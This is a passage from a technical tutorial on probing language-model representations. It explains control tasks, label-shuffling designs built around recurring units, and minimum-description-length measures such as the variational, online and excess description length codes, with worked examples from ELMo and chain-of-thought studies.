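Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 extends this to larger datasets. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of the vectors are linearly independent. The number of two-way labelings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

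$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

When $N \le d$, this equals $2^N$, the number of possible labelings. When $N = 2d$, it is exactly half that number. A linear probe on 4,096 dimensions can therefore fit any labeling of 2,000 points and half of all labelings of 8,192 points. As $N$ grows past $2d$, the share soon falls to almost zero. A bias term acts as one extra dimension.

The test is worth running even though the theorem gives the limit. Real vectors may not be in general position, for example when two prompts have the same representation. A penalty on large weights can also stop a probe from reaching a solution that exists. Jiang found that an overly strong penalty cut a probe's accuracy on real labels from 97.8% to 41.8% at one layer.

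In our example, a lightly penalized linear probe would score 100% on random training labels, and any larger probe would too, so the test can't rank them. It also doesn't show whether memorization could have helped on the held-out questions. Memorization can help there only if something the probe memorized in training comes up again in those questions.

### Attaching labels to something that recurs

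Exam questions don't recur, but their subjects do. Suppose half the questions are geography, where the model gets 90% right, and half are algebra, where it gets 30% right. A probe that only recognizes the subject can guess "right" for geography and "wrong" for algebra, and it will be correct for

$$\tfrac12(0.90) + \tfrac12(0.70) = 80\%$$

of questions. The researcher's 82% now looks much less interesting. There are two ways to build a control around the subject, and they answer different questions.

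One way is to follow the word-type recipe and draw a random label for each subject. This tests whether the probe can recognize the unit and memorize a label for it. The alternative is to keep the real labels but shuffle them among questions on the same subject, separately in the training and test sets. Geography questions are still "right" 90% of the time, but which ones are right is now random. This shuffle tests how well the probe would do if the label depended on nothing except the subject. If $P(u)$ is the share of examples in unit $u$ and $p(c \mid u)$ is the share of those with label $c$, the best score to expect is

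$$\sum_u P(u)\,\max_c\, p(c \mid u).$$

For a probe that recognizes subjects reliably, the three controls come out as follows:

| Control for the 82% probe | Expected control accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each question | 60% at most | 22 or more |
| Random label for each subject | Nearly 100% | About −18 |
| Real labels shuffled within each subject | 80% at most | 2 or more |

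Assigning each subject a random label is a poor control here because a probe can easily memorize the labels of two subjects. This control is more informative with thousands of units, such as words, because memorizing all their labels takes substantial capacity. With few units, shuffling labels within each unit is the better control.

The two designs would also give very different results for part-of-speech tagging. With random tags, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0. If they had shuffled the real tags among the tokens of each word type, a probe that identified every word could have scored around 90% on the control task, like a tagger that gives each word its most common tag. Selectivity would then have been around 7 points. Neither number is more correct, because the first reflects how hard it is for the probe to memorize arbitrary tags and the second how much of the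 real task is left after looking up words.

For sentences, the unit that recurs is often a single word. In the verb-number task of Wang and colleagues, no sentence opening appears in both the training and test sets, so a probe trained on a random label for each opening could not predict the test labels. The last token before the verb does recur across the two sets, so random labels can be assigned according to that token instead.

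Their choice matters because of how the sentences were selected. In each one, the subject and verb are separated by one to four nouns whose number is the opposite of the subject's, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The last word before the verb is often one of these nouns. A probe could therefore do well without tracking the subject, by learning that "cabinet" tends to precede a plural verb. This probably explains why the baseline that used only the last token performed so well.

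### Position in a chain of thought

Reasoning steps have another recurring unit, their position in the chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built two controls around it in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks and recorded the representation of every token in the model's chain of thought for each question. They then asked the same question again, told the model to answer immediately, and replaced the prompt's last representation with one from the chain. They labeled the inserted representation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of Llama's representations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

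A linear probe then predicted this label from the representation. Because the classes are unequal in size, the paper reports AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random recovering example above a random failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes averaged 0.836 on Llama and 0.796 on Qwen, with each question's whole chain kept on one side of the split.

Representations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore work out the position and predict that position's usual success rate. The two controls are:

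- **Origin control.** Every position gets one random label, which all representations at that position share. The overall share of recovering labels stays the same.
- **Within-position control.** The real labels are shuffled among representations at the same position, separately in each part of the data. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the questions that succeed there are random.

| Model and layer | Real task | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity (origin) | Selectivity (within position) |
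|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

In the within-position control, a probe that can use only the true success rate of each position barely beats guessing on average, so position explains little of the real score. The maximum possible score is much higher in the origin control, because a probe that identified positions perfectly could get almost every label right. A score near 0.6 on that control suggests that these linear probes are poor at memorizing labels for individual positions.

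Multistep Arithmetic is a large exception to the averages. Llama's probe scored 0.879 on it, among the seven highest of the 25 tasks, but its within-position selectivity was only 0.180, the lowest of all Llama's probes. The control therefore scored about 0.70, which means position is a strong clue to the label. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite the probe's high score as evidence that the label is decodable even when the model almost never answers correctly without reasoning. That claim still holds, but the control's high score weakens the evidence for it.

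Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes. It was lowest, at 0.042, for Qwen's probe on Causal Judgement, which may not have detected any signal, since its AUROC was 0.524 with a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds.

Neither control rules out that a probe relies on which question it sees. For 350 of the 9,120 questions, none of Llama's representations were recovering. A probe that could detect such questions would beat the within-position control, because that control makes it random which questions succeed. Shuffling labels among each question's representations would test this, because every question would keep its success rate. Similarly, if recovering representations tend to fall on certain tokens, such as numbers, a control would have to shuffle labels within token types.

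An intervention in the same paper gives some evidence about differences within a question. When the researchers turned the last representation of Llama's direct prompt toward the average of a question's recovering representations, accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. When they turned it toward the average of the failed representations from the same chain, accuracy fell to 9%. Question difficulty can't explain this contrast, but it is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers had sorted the representations by whether inserting them produced the right answer.

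They also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks, but without the origin control. Position 12, for example, gets unrelated random labels in different tasks, so no probe could transfer them. Using the control here would repeat the exam researcher's mistake, because nothing with a fixed label recurs between training and test. The within-position control still works because early positions may succeed more often in both tasks. It scored 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

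#### Swapping the labels of whole sequences

Position can also be a clue in artificial tasks. Jiang trained small networks to track how deeply brackets are nested in a string, with depths from 0 to 10, and probed them for the depth at each position. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number. A probe that reads only position can therefore rule out about half the depths. Jiang's chance level of 9.1%, or one in eleven, does not account for this.

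Shuffling whole trajectories provides a fairer comparison. Each sequence gets the complete list of labels from another sequence of the same length. The labels still change by one at each step, and so still alternate between odd and even, but they no longer match the brackets. A probe can then predict them only from position.

The correction doesn't affect the claim that depth is readable, since the best probes scored close to 100%. It could matter for erasure, where Jiang deleted up to 100 probe directions from layers of 128 dimensions to try to reduce new probes to chance. The new probes still scored between 31% and 45% on bracket depth, and some of that accuracy may come from position rather than depth.

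### When the label is a number

For probes that predict a number, Wang and colleagues subtract one $R^2$ from another. If $E$ is the probe's mean squared error and $V$ is the variance of the labels, then $R^2 = 1 - E/V$, the fraction by which the probe reduces the error compared with always guessing the average.

Their control for word-pair probabilities gives each pair one random value, much as a word-type control gives each word type one random label. But they assigned 80% of the pairs to training and the rest to the test, so no pair appears in both. The control values in the test are therefore unpredictable, and all the control scores for these tasks are negative.

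They are negative, rather than zero, because a wrong guess far from the average costs more than a wrong guess close to it. If the random values have mean $\mu$ and variance $V$, and the probe's guess is $\hat y$, the expected squared error is

$$V + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - \mu)^2\big],$$

which gives an $R^2$ of about $-\mathbb{E}[(\hat y - \mu)^2]/V$. The more the control probe's guesses spread out, the lower it scores. Subtracting a negative number then raises the selectivity above the real score, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A probe that overfits its control labels more will look more selective, the opposite of what the measure is for.

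For example, their hardest target is how much the word two places back changes a word's probability when the word in between is known. The best probe on the 1-billion-parameter model reached an $R^2$ of 0.179. If its control scored −0.10, the selectivity would be 0.279, even though the probe explains less than a fifth of the variation.

Another option is to measure the error reduction relative to the control itself:

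$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{real}}}{E_{\text{control}}}.$$

This is never greater than 1, but it can still exceed the real $R^2$. With $V = 1$, a real error of 0.2 and a control error of 1.2, it gives 0.83, while the real $R^2$ is 0.80.

A better solution is to choose a unit that recurs. Wang and colleagues kept only test pairs whose two words both appear in the training pairs. An experimenter could therefore draw one random value for each second word and give it to every pair ending in that word. This would test whether the probe can memorize a value for the word and ignore the context. For Wang and colleagues' simplest target, the frequency of a single word, no words recur, so a control task can't measure memorization and the result to report is the real $R^2$ on unseen words.

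### When the control is easier than the real task

Two of the grammatical properties in the same study had negative selectivity at every checkpoint in both models. One is dependency length, the distance and direction from a word to its head, sorted into nine classes. The other is dependency depth, the number of steps from a word to the root of the sentence, sorted into twelve classes.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the control labels, which depend only on word type. Word identity is easy to read from the representations, while length and depth depend mostly on the rest of the sentence. This makes the control task easier than the real one, as it was for some of Hewitt and Liang's probes on dependency edges.

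Negative selectivity doesn't show that the probe solved the real task by memorization. If a word's depth varies a lot between sentences, a probe that only looks up the word's usual depth will do poorly. Shuffling the real labels within each word type would measure how well such a lookup can do. For example, "the" usually attaches to a noun one or two words to its right, and this control would keep that regularity while removing everything the context adds. The probe could score higher on the real task than on this control even where ordinary selectivity is negative.

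The negative values did little harm when selectivity was used to follow a property through training. The control scores hardly changed, so the selectivity curve was often just the accuracy curve shifted down. Selectivity for length and depth rose steadily during training, even though it stayed below zero. Wang and colleagues compared when each property's readability rose fastest with when the alignment between the model's training gradients and the probe's directions peaked. Using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the order of these two events in only 2 of 24 comparisons. They still advise caution with any property whose selectivity is negative overall.

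### Do control tasks ever not apply?

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses probes to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word. It calls control tasks inapplicable, mainly because no word appears in both the training and test sets. It adds that a long word split into several tokens is a new combination with its own count, and that a token's identity doesn't reveal its spelling.

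The split rules out the standard recipe only for whole words. In one setting, the probe reads the final token of a word, and words in the training and test sets can share that token. Suppose the model splits "kindness" and "darkness" so that both end in the token "ness". A probe for the letter "s" that has learned to answer "two" for "ness" gets both right without counting anything. As a control, an experimenter could give each final token a random count, or shuffle the real counts among words with the same final token.

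In a different setting, the study probes individual tokens and also keeps the token types in the training and test sets separate, which prevents this shortcut. Other shortcuts don't involve memorizing particular words or tokens, so no such split can prevent them. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could estimate the count from the length. Shuffling the counts among words of equal length would measure how much that helps. Grammatical number is also a clue, because plural nouns usually contain an "s". It is unlikely to explain the overall result, though, since it works for only one letter and the study found high accuracy for most of the alphabet. Length is harder to rule out because it could help with every letter.

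The study also relies on its linear probe having little capacity to memorize. This is its weakest argument, because a linear probe can fit many labels when its input has thousands of dimensions.

### Choosing the unit

A control can only test for a shortcut that the experimenter has thought of, so the design starts there.

1. **Name the shortcut.** Complete the sentence "the probe could do well by recognizing ___ and guessing its usual label". The blank might be a word, the subject of a question, a prompt template, or a position in a chain.
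2. **Check that the unit recurs.** Count how many test examples belong to units that also occur in training. If none do, look for smaller units inside them, such as the last token of a sentence. Also look for general properties, such as length, that apply to new examples.
3. **Randomize the labels at that unit.** Draw one random label per unit to find out whether the probe can memorize them. Shuffle the real labels within each unit to find out how much the unit explains. With only a few units, use the shuffle.
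4. **Keep everything else the same.** Use the same representations, split and probe settings for the real and control tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for instance, reused the penalty they had chosen for each real probe. This keeps the probes identical, but it may put the control at a slight disadvantage, since a different penalty might suit it better.
5. **Work out the ceiling and report both scores.** A control score of 60% means one thing if a perfect memory could reach 97%, and another if it could reach only 62%.

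After shuffling labels within subjects, the researcher with the exam questions might notice that long questions are harder, or that the model does worse on questions containing "not". Each possibility needs its own shuffle. She can also combine shuffles by moving labels only among questions that match in both subject and length, as long as each group is large enough to pair most questions with another question's label.

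## Measuring description length instead of accuracy

Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorize, but the result varies widely with the probe's size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed keeping ordinary probes and changing the score. Their score is the description length, or codelength, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Lower is better, so a probe that reaches 97% accuracy with a short rule scores better than one that needs a long list of words to reach the same accuracy.

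The method treats probing as a communication problem between a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the representation of every word in a corpus, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. She has to send every tag individually if the representations carry no information about the tags. If the representations of nouns have something in common, she can save bits by describing that pattern once.

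### From probabilities to bits

Suppose for now that Alice and Bob share a trained probe, which gives each possible label $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for the representation $x$. A basic result of information theory lets them build a code in which a label with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a label with probability 1/8 takes three. The whole message takes

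$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits, plus at most one. This is the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers normally minimize in training, added up over all the labels. Software usually reports the loss in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits.

Without a probe, Alice can use a uniform code, which encodes each of the $n$ labels in $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. The Penn Treebank's training set has 950,028 tokens and 45 tags, so its uniform code takes about 5.2 million bits. Voita and Titov divide the uniform codelength by the probe's codelength and call the result compression. Their figures are consistent with a kilobit of 1,024 bits, which makes the uniform code 5,095 kbits long.

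The uniform code is a weak baseline when some labels are much more common than others. If 90% of binary labels are "yes", a code based on that frequency alone needs only 0.47 bits per label, which gives a compression of 2.1 without using the representations.

Codelength also depends on the probe's confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. Two probes that each get 90% of binary labels right can therefore have different codelengths. A probe that always gives its guess a probability of 0.9 needs an average of 0.47 bits per label. If the other always gives its guess a probability of 0.999, its correct guesses take almost no bits, but each mistake takes about 10, so it averages 1.00 bits per label, about the same as sending the labels without a probe.

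### Paying for the probe's weights

Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, and he can't train it himself without the labels. She could send its weights first and then the labels, but the weights would take too many bits. Voita and Titov's main probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, sending it would take nearly 13 times as many bits as sending every tag with the uniform code.

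Most weights don't need 32 bits of precision. The variational code takes advantage of this by treating each weight as a range of plausible values. Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$. Training then produces a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for those that need not be. The codelength is

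$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}[L_\theta],$$

where $L_\theta$ is the number of bits that the labels take when the probe's weights are $\theta$. The first term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures in bits how far training has moved the weights from the prior. This is the cost of the probe. The second term is the expected cost of the labels when the weights come from $\beta$.

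For example, let the prior for one weight be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the task requires a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, encoding the weight takes 2.8 bits. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.1 bits. A weight that isn't needed for the task can keep its prior distribution, which takes 0 bits.

Voita and Titov used a more complex prior that favors removing whole units from the probe during training. The probe therefore shrinks as it trains, and researchers can inspect what is left.

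### Paying as the probe learns

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and the random seed. They then proceed in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far. Because they follow the same procedure, they end up with identical probes.
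3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block.
4. They train a new probe on the longer list of labels and repeat until Bob has them all.

If the blocks end at labels $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_s$ are the weights learned from the first $t_s$ labels, the total is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_s}(y_j \mid x_j)}.$$

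Suppose Alice has 100 binary labels, split into blocks that end at labels 10, 20, 50 and 100. For each block, the table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current probe assigns to the correct labels, and the resulting code length.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has learned from | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | None | 0.50 (10.0 bits) | 0.50 (10.0 bits) |
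| 11–20 | 10 | 0.80 (3.2 bits) | 0.50 (10.0 bits) |
| 21–50 | 20 | 0.90 (4.6 bits) | 0.55 (25.9 bits) |
| 51–100 | 50 | 0.95 (3.7 bits) | 0.70 (25.7 bits) |
| Total | | 21.5 bits | 71.6 bits |

The real task follows a rule that the probe learns from a few examples, so later labels take few bits to encode. The control probe can predict a word's random label only after training on that word. Even if it had caught up and reached 0.95 on the last block, its total would still be 49.6 bits. Final accuracy would then not distinguish the tasks, but codelength would still reflect how long the control probe took to learn.

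The online code also estimates how many bits are needed to describe the probe. Voita and Titov train a final probe on all the labels, compute how many bits the labels would take if the receiver already had that probe, and subtract this from the online codelength. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, had interpreted the same difference as the information the trained weights contain about the data.

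In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this interpretation, which had previously been informal. They show that the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights under the distribution that the training procedure produces. The result applies when the final network fits nearly all its training labels. A large probe that has memorized its control labels meets this condition better than a small linear probe that misses many of them.

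### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, including the control task. Layer 0 is the vector computed from a word's spelling, and layers 1 and 2 are the recurrent layers. Each cell gives the result for the real task, then the result for the control task, with codelengths in kbits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
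|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, accuracy differs by less than 6 points between real and random tags, but encoding the random tags takes more than five times as many bits. The number of bits needed for random tags also rises with each layer, probably because word identity becomes harder to extract further from the input. Real tags, however, need the fewest bits on layer 1.

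The most striking case is layer 0, where the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. Accuracy and codelength are both correct here because they measure different things, though Voita and Titov say that accuracy is wrong and codelength is right. A word's spelling completely determines its control tag but not always its real one, as with "love", so the control task is more predictable from layer 0. It is also harder to learn, as its longer codelength shows.

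On a much larger corpus, the control task might even have the shorter description length at layer 0. Once the probe has learned a word's control tag, encoding that tag takes very few bits, but ambiguous words in the real task still take extra bits however many examples the probe has seen.

#### The size of the pruned probes

The variational probes began with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the inputs and hidden units that remained after training, with the number of weights needed to connect them to each other and to the 45 outputs:

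| ELMo layer | Real task | Weights | Control task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 17,220 | 427–214–137 | 126,861 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 40,020 | 824–272–260 | 306,548 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 61,170 | 815–308–481 | 420,813 |

The control-task probes keep about seven times as many weights as the real-task probes on every layer. Layer 0 has the smallest real-task probe but the longest real-task code, so most of its extra bits must come from tags that the probe can't predict.

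However, pruning doesn't find the smallest probe that works. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, Hewitt and Liang's probe with one hidden layer of 10 units was about as accurate as the pruned layer 1 probe, with about a quarter as many weights (10,690).

#### Ten probe settings and five seeds

Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units each. On layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, and the two exceptions were the probes with 50 units. The codelength for the random tags was always at least 1.5 times that for the real tags. On layers 1 and 2, all ten probes were more accurate on the real tags.

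The codelength for real tags varied little across probes. On layer 1, it ranged from 82 to 85 kbits with the variational code and from 87 to 96 kbits with the online code. The codelength for the control task varied much more, from 468 to 648 kbits with the variational code and from 477 to 790 kbits with the online code. It was longest for the smallest probes, which have the most trouble memorizing.

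The size of the gap between the description lengths of the control task and the real task depends on the probe, as selectivity does, which matters if the gap is used as a measurement. With the online code, the control task's description length is 5.4 times the real task's for a probe with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, but 8.8 times for one with 50 units. Voita and Titov are still right that one need not search for a probe setting to see which task is harder to learn.

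Which layer has the higher accuracy can also depend on the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% on real tags and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%. Codelength clearly favored layer 1 with all five seeds, although selectivity favors layer 2 in the same experiment.

### A partly random ELMo

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov tested whether ELMo's training made linguistic properties easier to extract. They kept ELMo's trained spelling layer but replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. A random recurrent layer still mixes in information from neighboring words, so probes on such networks can be surprisingly accurate.

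They probed for seven properties, including the type of a phrase, the role a phrase plays in an event, and whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference). Each cell lists the results for layer 0, the trained layer 1 and the random layer 1. Codelengths are in kbits.

| Task | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 97.8 / 95.7 | 483 / 209 / 273 | 462 / 192 / 294 |
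| Phrase type | 75.9 / 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,181 / 603 / 877 | 1,149 / 570 / 1,081 |
| Dependency label | 80.9 / 94.0 / 90.3 | 158 / 80 / 103 | 175 / 74 / 106 |
| Named entity | 92.3 / 95.0 / 93.5 | 40 / 27 / 34 | 40 / 27 / 35 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 / 91.9 / 84.4 | 411 / 228 / 306 | 381 / 212 / 365 |
| Coreference | 89.9 / 92.9 / 90.7 | 57.4 / 50.3 / 54.5 | 60 / 51 / 65 |
| Relation between phrases | 55.8 / 75.2 / 69.1 | 11.5 / 8.0 / 9.7 | 15.9 / 8.8 / 11.8 |

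On every task, layer 1 has a shorter code with trained weights than with random ones. For part-of-speech tagging, using random weights lowers accuracy by only 2.1 points but makes the online code 53% longer. This is good evidence that training made the tags easier to extract.

Voita and Titov go further and say that, for all tasks, the random network's compression is closer to that of layer 0 than to that of the trained network. On layer 1, this holds for the online code but not always for the variational one. For parts of speech, variational compression is 23.4 on layer 0, 41.4 on layer 1 of the random network and 54.0 on layer 1 of the trained network, so the random network is closer to the trained one. Dependency labels are also an exception, but by a smaller margin.

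The comparison also depends on whether one uses compression or bits. With the variational code, moving from layer 0 to the trained layer 1 saves 274 kbits on parts of speech, and moving to the random layer 1 saves 210 kbits, or 77% as much. Compression is a ratio that grows quickly once codes are short, so it makes the random layer look worse.

Coreference doesn't fit the general pattern well. Voita and Titov report that even random contextual layers beat the spelling vectors, but with the online code, random layer 1 does worse on coreference than layer 0. On layer 2, the variational code is 56.8 kbits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one, so training appears to have made coreference slightly harder to extract. The online code gives the opposite result for that layer, with 55 kbits for the trained network and 65 for the random one.

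### More data can change the ranking

Codelength is the total number of bits needed to send all the labels, including those sent before the probe has learned much. A representation that helps the probe learn from the first few labels can therefore have a shorter codelength than another representation on a small dataset but a longer one on a large dataset.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give an example with two representations of the same data. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and its label is the parity of a fixed, secret subset of them (1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones, 0 otherwise). The first representation is the label with some errors in it. The second is the raw input, from which a suitable learner can work out the subset exactly after about $d$ examples.

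Suppose $d = 100$ and the noisy label is wrong 10% of the time. Given the noisy label, encoding the true label takes 0.47 bits per example, ignoring the few bits needed to learn how reliable the noisy label is. Given the raw input, it takes one bit per example for about the first 100 examples and none after that. The noisy label therefore gives a shorter total code after 100 examples (47 bits against 100) but a much longer one after 1,000 (469 bits against just over 100).

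The same reversal occurred when Whitney and colleagues probed ELMo for parts of speech with Voita and Titov's setup. These codelengths are in nats:

| Number of labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

The spelling layer looks best with 461 labels and worst with 474,838. The ranking with 474,838 labels matches the one Voita and Titov found on the full training set. The ranking with 461 labels is still useful to someone who will only ever have that many, but it is misleading as a general statement about which ELMo layer represents parts of speech best.

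Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the quality of the probe instead of the amount of data. The researcher chooses a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples, the two measures are

$$\text{surplus description length} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon),$$

$$\varepsilon \text{ sample complexity} = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

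Surplus description length counts only the loss above a target $\varepsilon$, so it stops growing once the probe reaches that target. Sample complexity is the number of labeled examples the probe needs to reach it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, layer 1 needed 237,967 examples and layer 2 needed 474,838. Layer 0 never reached the target, so the method gives only a lower bound of 474,838. With 461 examples, it gives only a lower bound for every layer, so the layers can't be ranked yet.

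The choice of $\varepsilon$ can change the ranking too. In the parity example, a target of 0.5 bits favors the noisy label, which reaches it almost at once, while a target of 0.1 bits rules the noisy label out. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target. This makes the choice explicit and guarantees that the task is solvable from the raw data, but another researcher could reasonably choose a different target. Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that the new measures still depend on the probe and how it is trained.

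### Blocks, priors and training procedures

The online codelength depends on where the blocks end. If Alice sends the 100 labels from the worked example in two blocks of 50, the real task takes $50 + 3.7 = 53.7$ bits instead of 21.5, even though the representations are the same. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubled the amount sent. Anyone comparing layers or models should use the same block schedule throughout and publish it. On small datasets, the order of the examples can also make a large difference, so the codelength is worth averaging over several orders.

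Large networks can do badly in the early blocks because they overfit the few labels they have. Blier and Ollivier saw this with an image classifier on the ten-class dataset CIFAR10. After 1,000 images, the network predicted new labels better than the uniform code, but its total code length didn't fall below the uniform code's until 5,000 images. They recommend letting the sender switch between models, for example from one that stopped training early to one that trained for longer.

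The training procedure may also use labels that the codelength doesn't count. Voita and Titov's standard probes stop training when their loss on a development set stops improving. If the online code does the same, Bob also needs the 40,117 development tags, which would take 215 kbits to send with the uniform code. That is more than twice the reported codelength of the real tags on layer 1. Comparisons between layers can still be fair, since the development tags would add the same amount to each, but the absolute codelength would understate the length of the full message.

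Their ten settings varied only the number and size of the hidden layers, so they don't test most of these choices. All the probes used the same optimizer, learning rate and data.

#### Can we trust the variational code?

The variational code also depends on an arbitrary choice, the prior. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. The KL term therefore measures a probe's complexity only relative to the researcher's choice of prior.

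Results differ on how much the choice of prior matters. Blier and Ollivier tried several priors on image classifiers, got similar results, and did not expect the prior to be a key factor. He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, trained networks to generate handwritten digits and found good codelengths only when the prior's standard deviation was close to 0.1. The two results need not conflict, because He and Lin used a different task and a code that updated a distribution over the weights after each digit class. He and Lin also explain that the prior matters less as the amount of data grows. This suggests that the choice of prior needs more caution in Voita and Titov's relation task, which has 6,851 training examples, than in their part-of-speech task, which has two million tags.

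The variational code can also be far too long. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took 22.2 kbits and their best online code took 4.1. On CIFAR10, the figures were 89.0 and 45.3. Voita and Titov found no such gap for probes. On ELMo's real tags, the two codes are within about 13% of each other, and the variational one is shorter. They suggest that the difference may come from the variational method, since Blier and Ollivier used independent normal distributions for the weights. Blier and Ollivier also got their best variational codes from small networks and their best online codes from deeper ones.

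Each code gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible message, so when the two differ, the shorter one is closer to that minimum. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the codes agree more on rankings than on lengths. For phrase types on the random ELMo, the online code is 23% longer than the variational one. The rankings also differ in places. The variational code ranks the trained layer 1 ahead of layer 2 on all seven tasks, but the online code ranks layer 2 slightly ahead for named entities and relations. A researcher whose conclusion depends on a small difference should compute both.

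### Random labels without recurring units

The exam researcher from the previous section, who gave every question its own random label, might hope that description length would rescue her control. Blier and Ollivier prove that it can't. If $n$ labels are independent and uniformly random, then with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\delta}$ every possible code needs at least

$$n \log_2 K - \delta - 1$$

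bits. With $\delta = 10$, the chance of saving more than 11 bits is less than one in a thousand, whatever the probe and whatever the representations. When Blier and Ollivier trained a variational network on random digit labels, its weights ended up containing no information and the code was as long as the uniform one. With the true labels, about half the codelength was information in the weights.

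The online code differs in that the part of its length attributed to the probe can consist of memorized labels. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit 2,000 random binary labels perfectly, so Bob would need almost no extra bits to recover the labels if he had the final probe. Subtracting those few bits from an online code of 2,000 bits or more attributes nearly the whole length to the probe, even though those bits only encode memorized labels and won't help predict new ones.

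Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a difference that leaves out such memorization:

$$\text{excess description length} = L^{\text{online}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}},$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. On independent random labels, this is close to zero because the final model does no better on new examples than it did at the start. If the model overfits, the result can be negative. On a word-type control task, it would be large, since the random tags do carry over to new tokens of the same words. Unlike surplus description length, it doesn't require a target or an estimate of the best possible loss.

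Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to tell whether fine-tuning draws out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. The measure should also work for probes, because it needs only the online codelength and a test loss.

### Description length in later studies

Researchers now also use the online code to study current language models, usually in place of probe accuracy. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study gender information. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe to assess explanations that mark which parts of a text a model relied on.

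A short code is evidence that a representation carries a property, so researchers trying to remove a property aim for a long one. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, trained a module to strip attributes such as gender, race and age from BERT's representations. They report that the codelength for these attributes rose significantly compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The attributes were therefore harder to extract with their probes, but a long code is weaker evidence of absence than a short code is of presence. Compression is possible only if the information is there, but it can fail because the probe was unsuitable or had too few examples.

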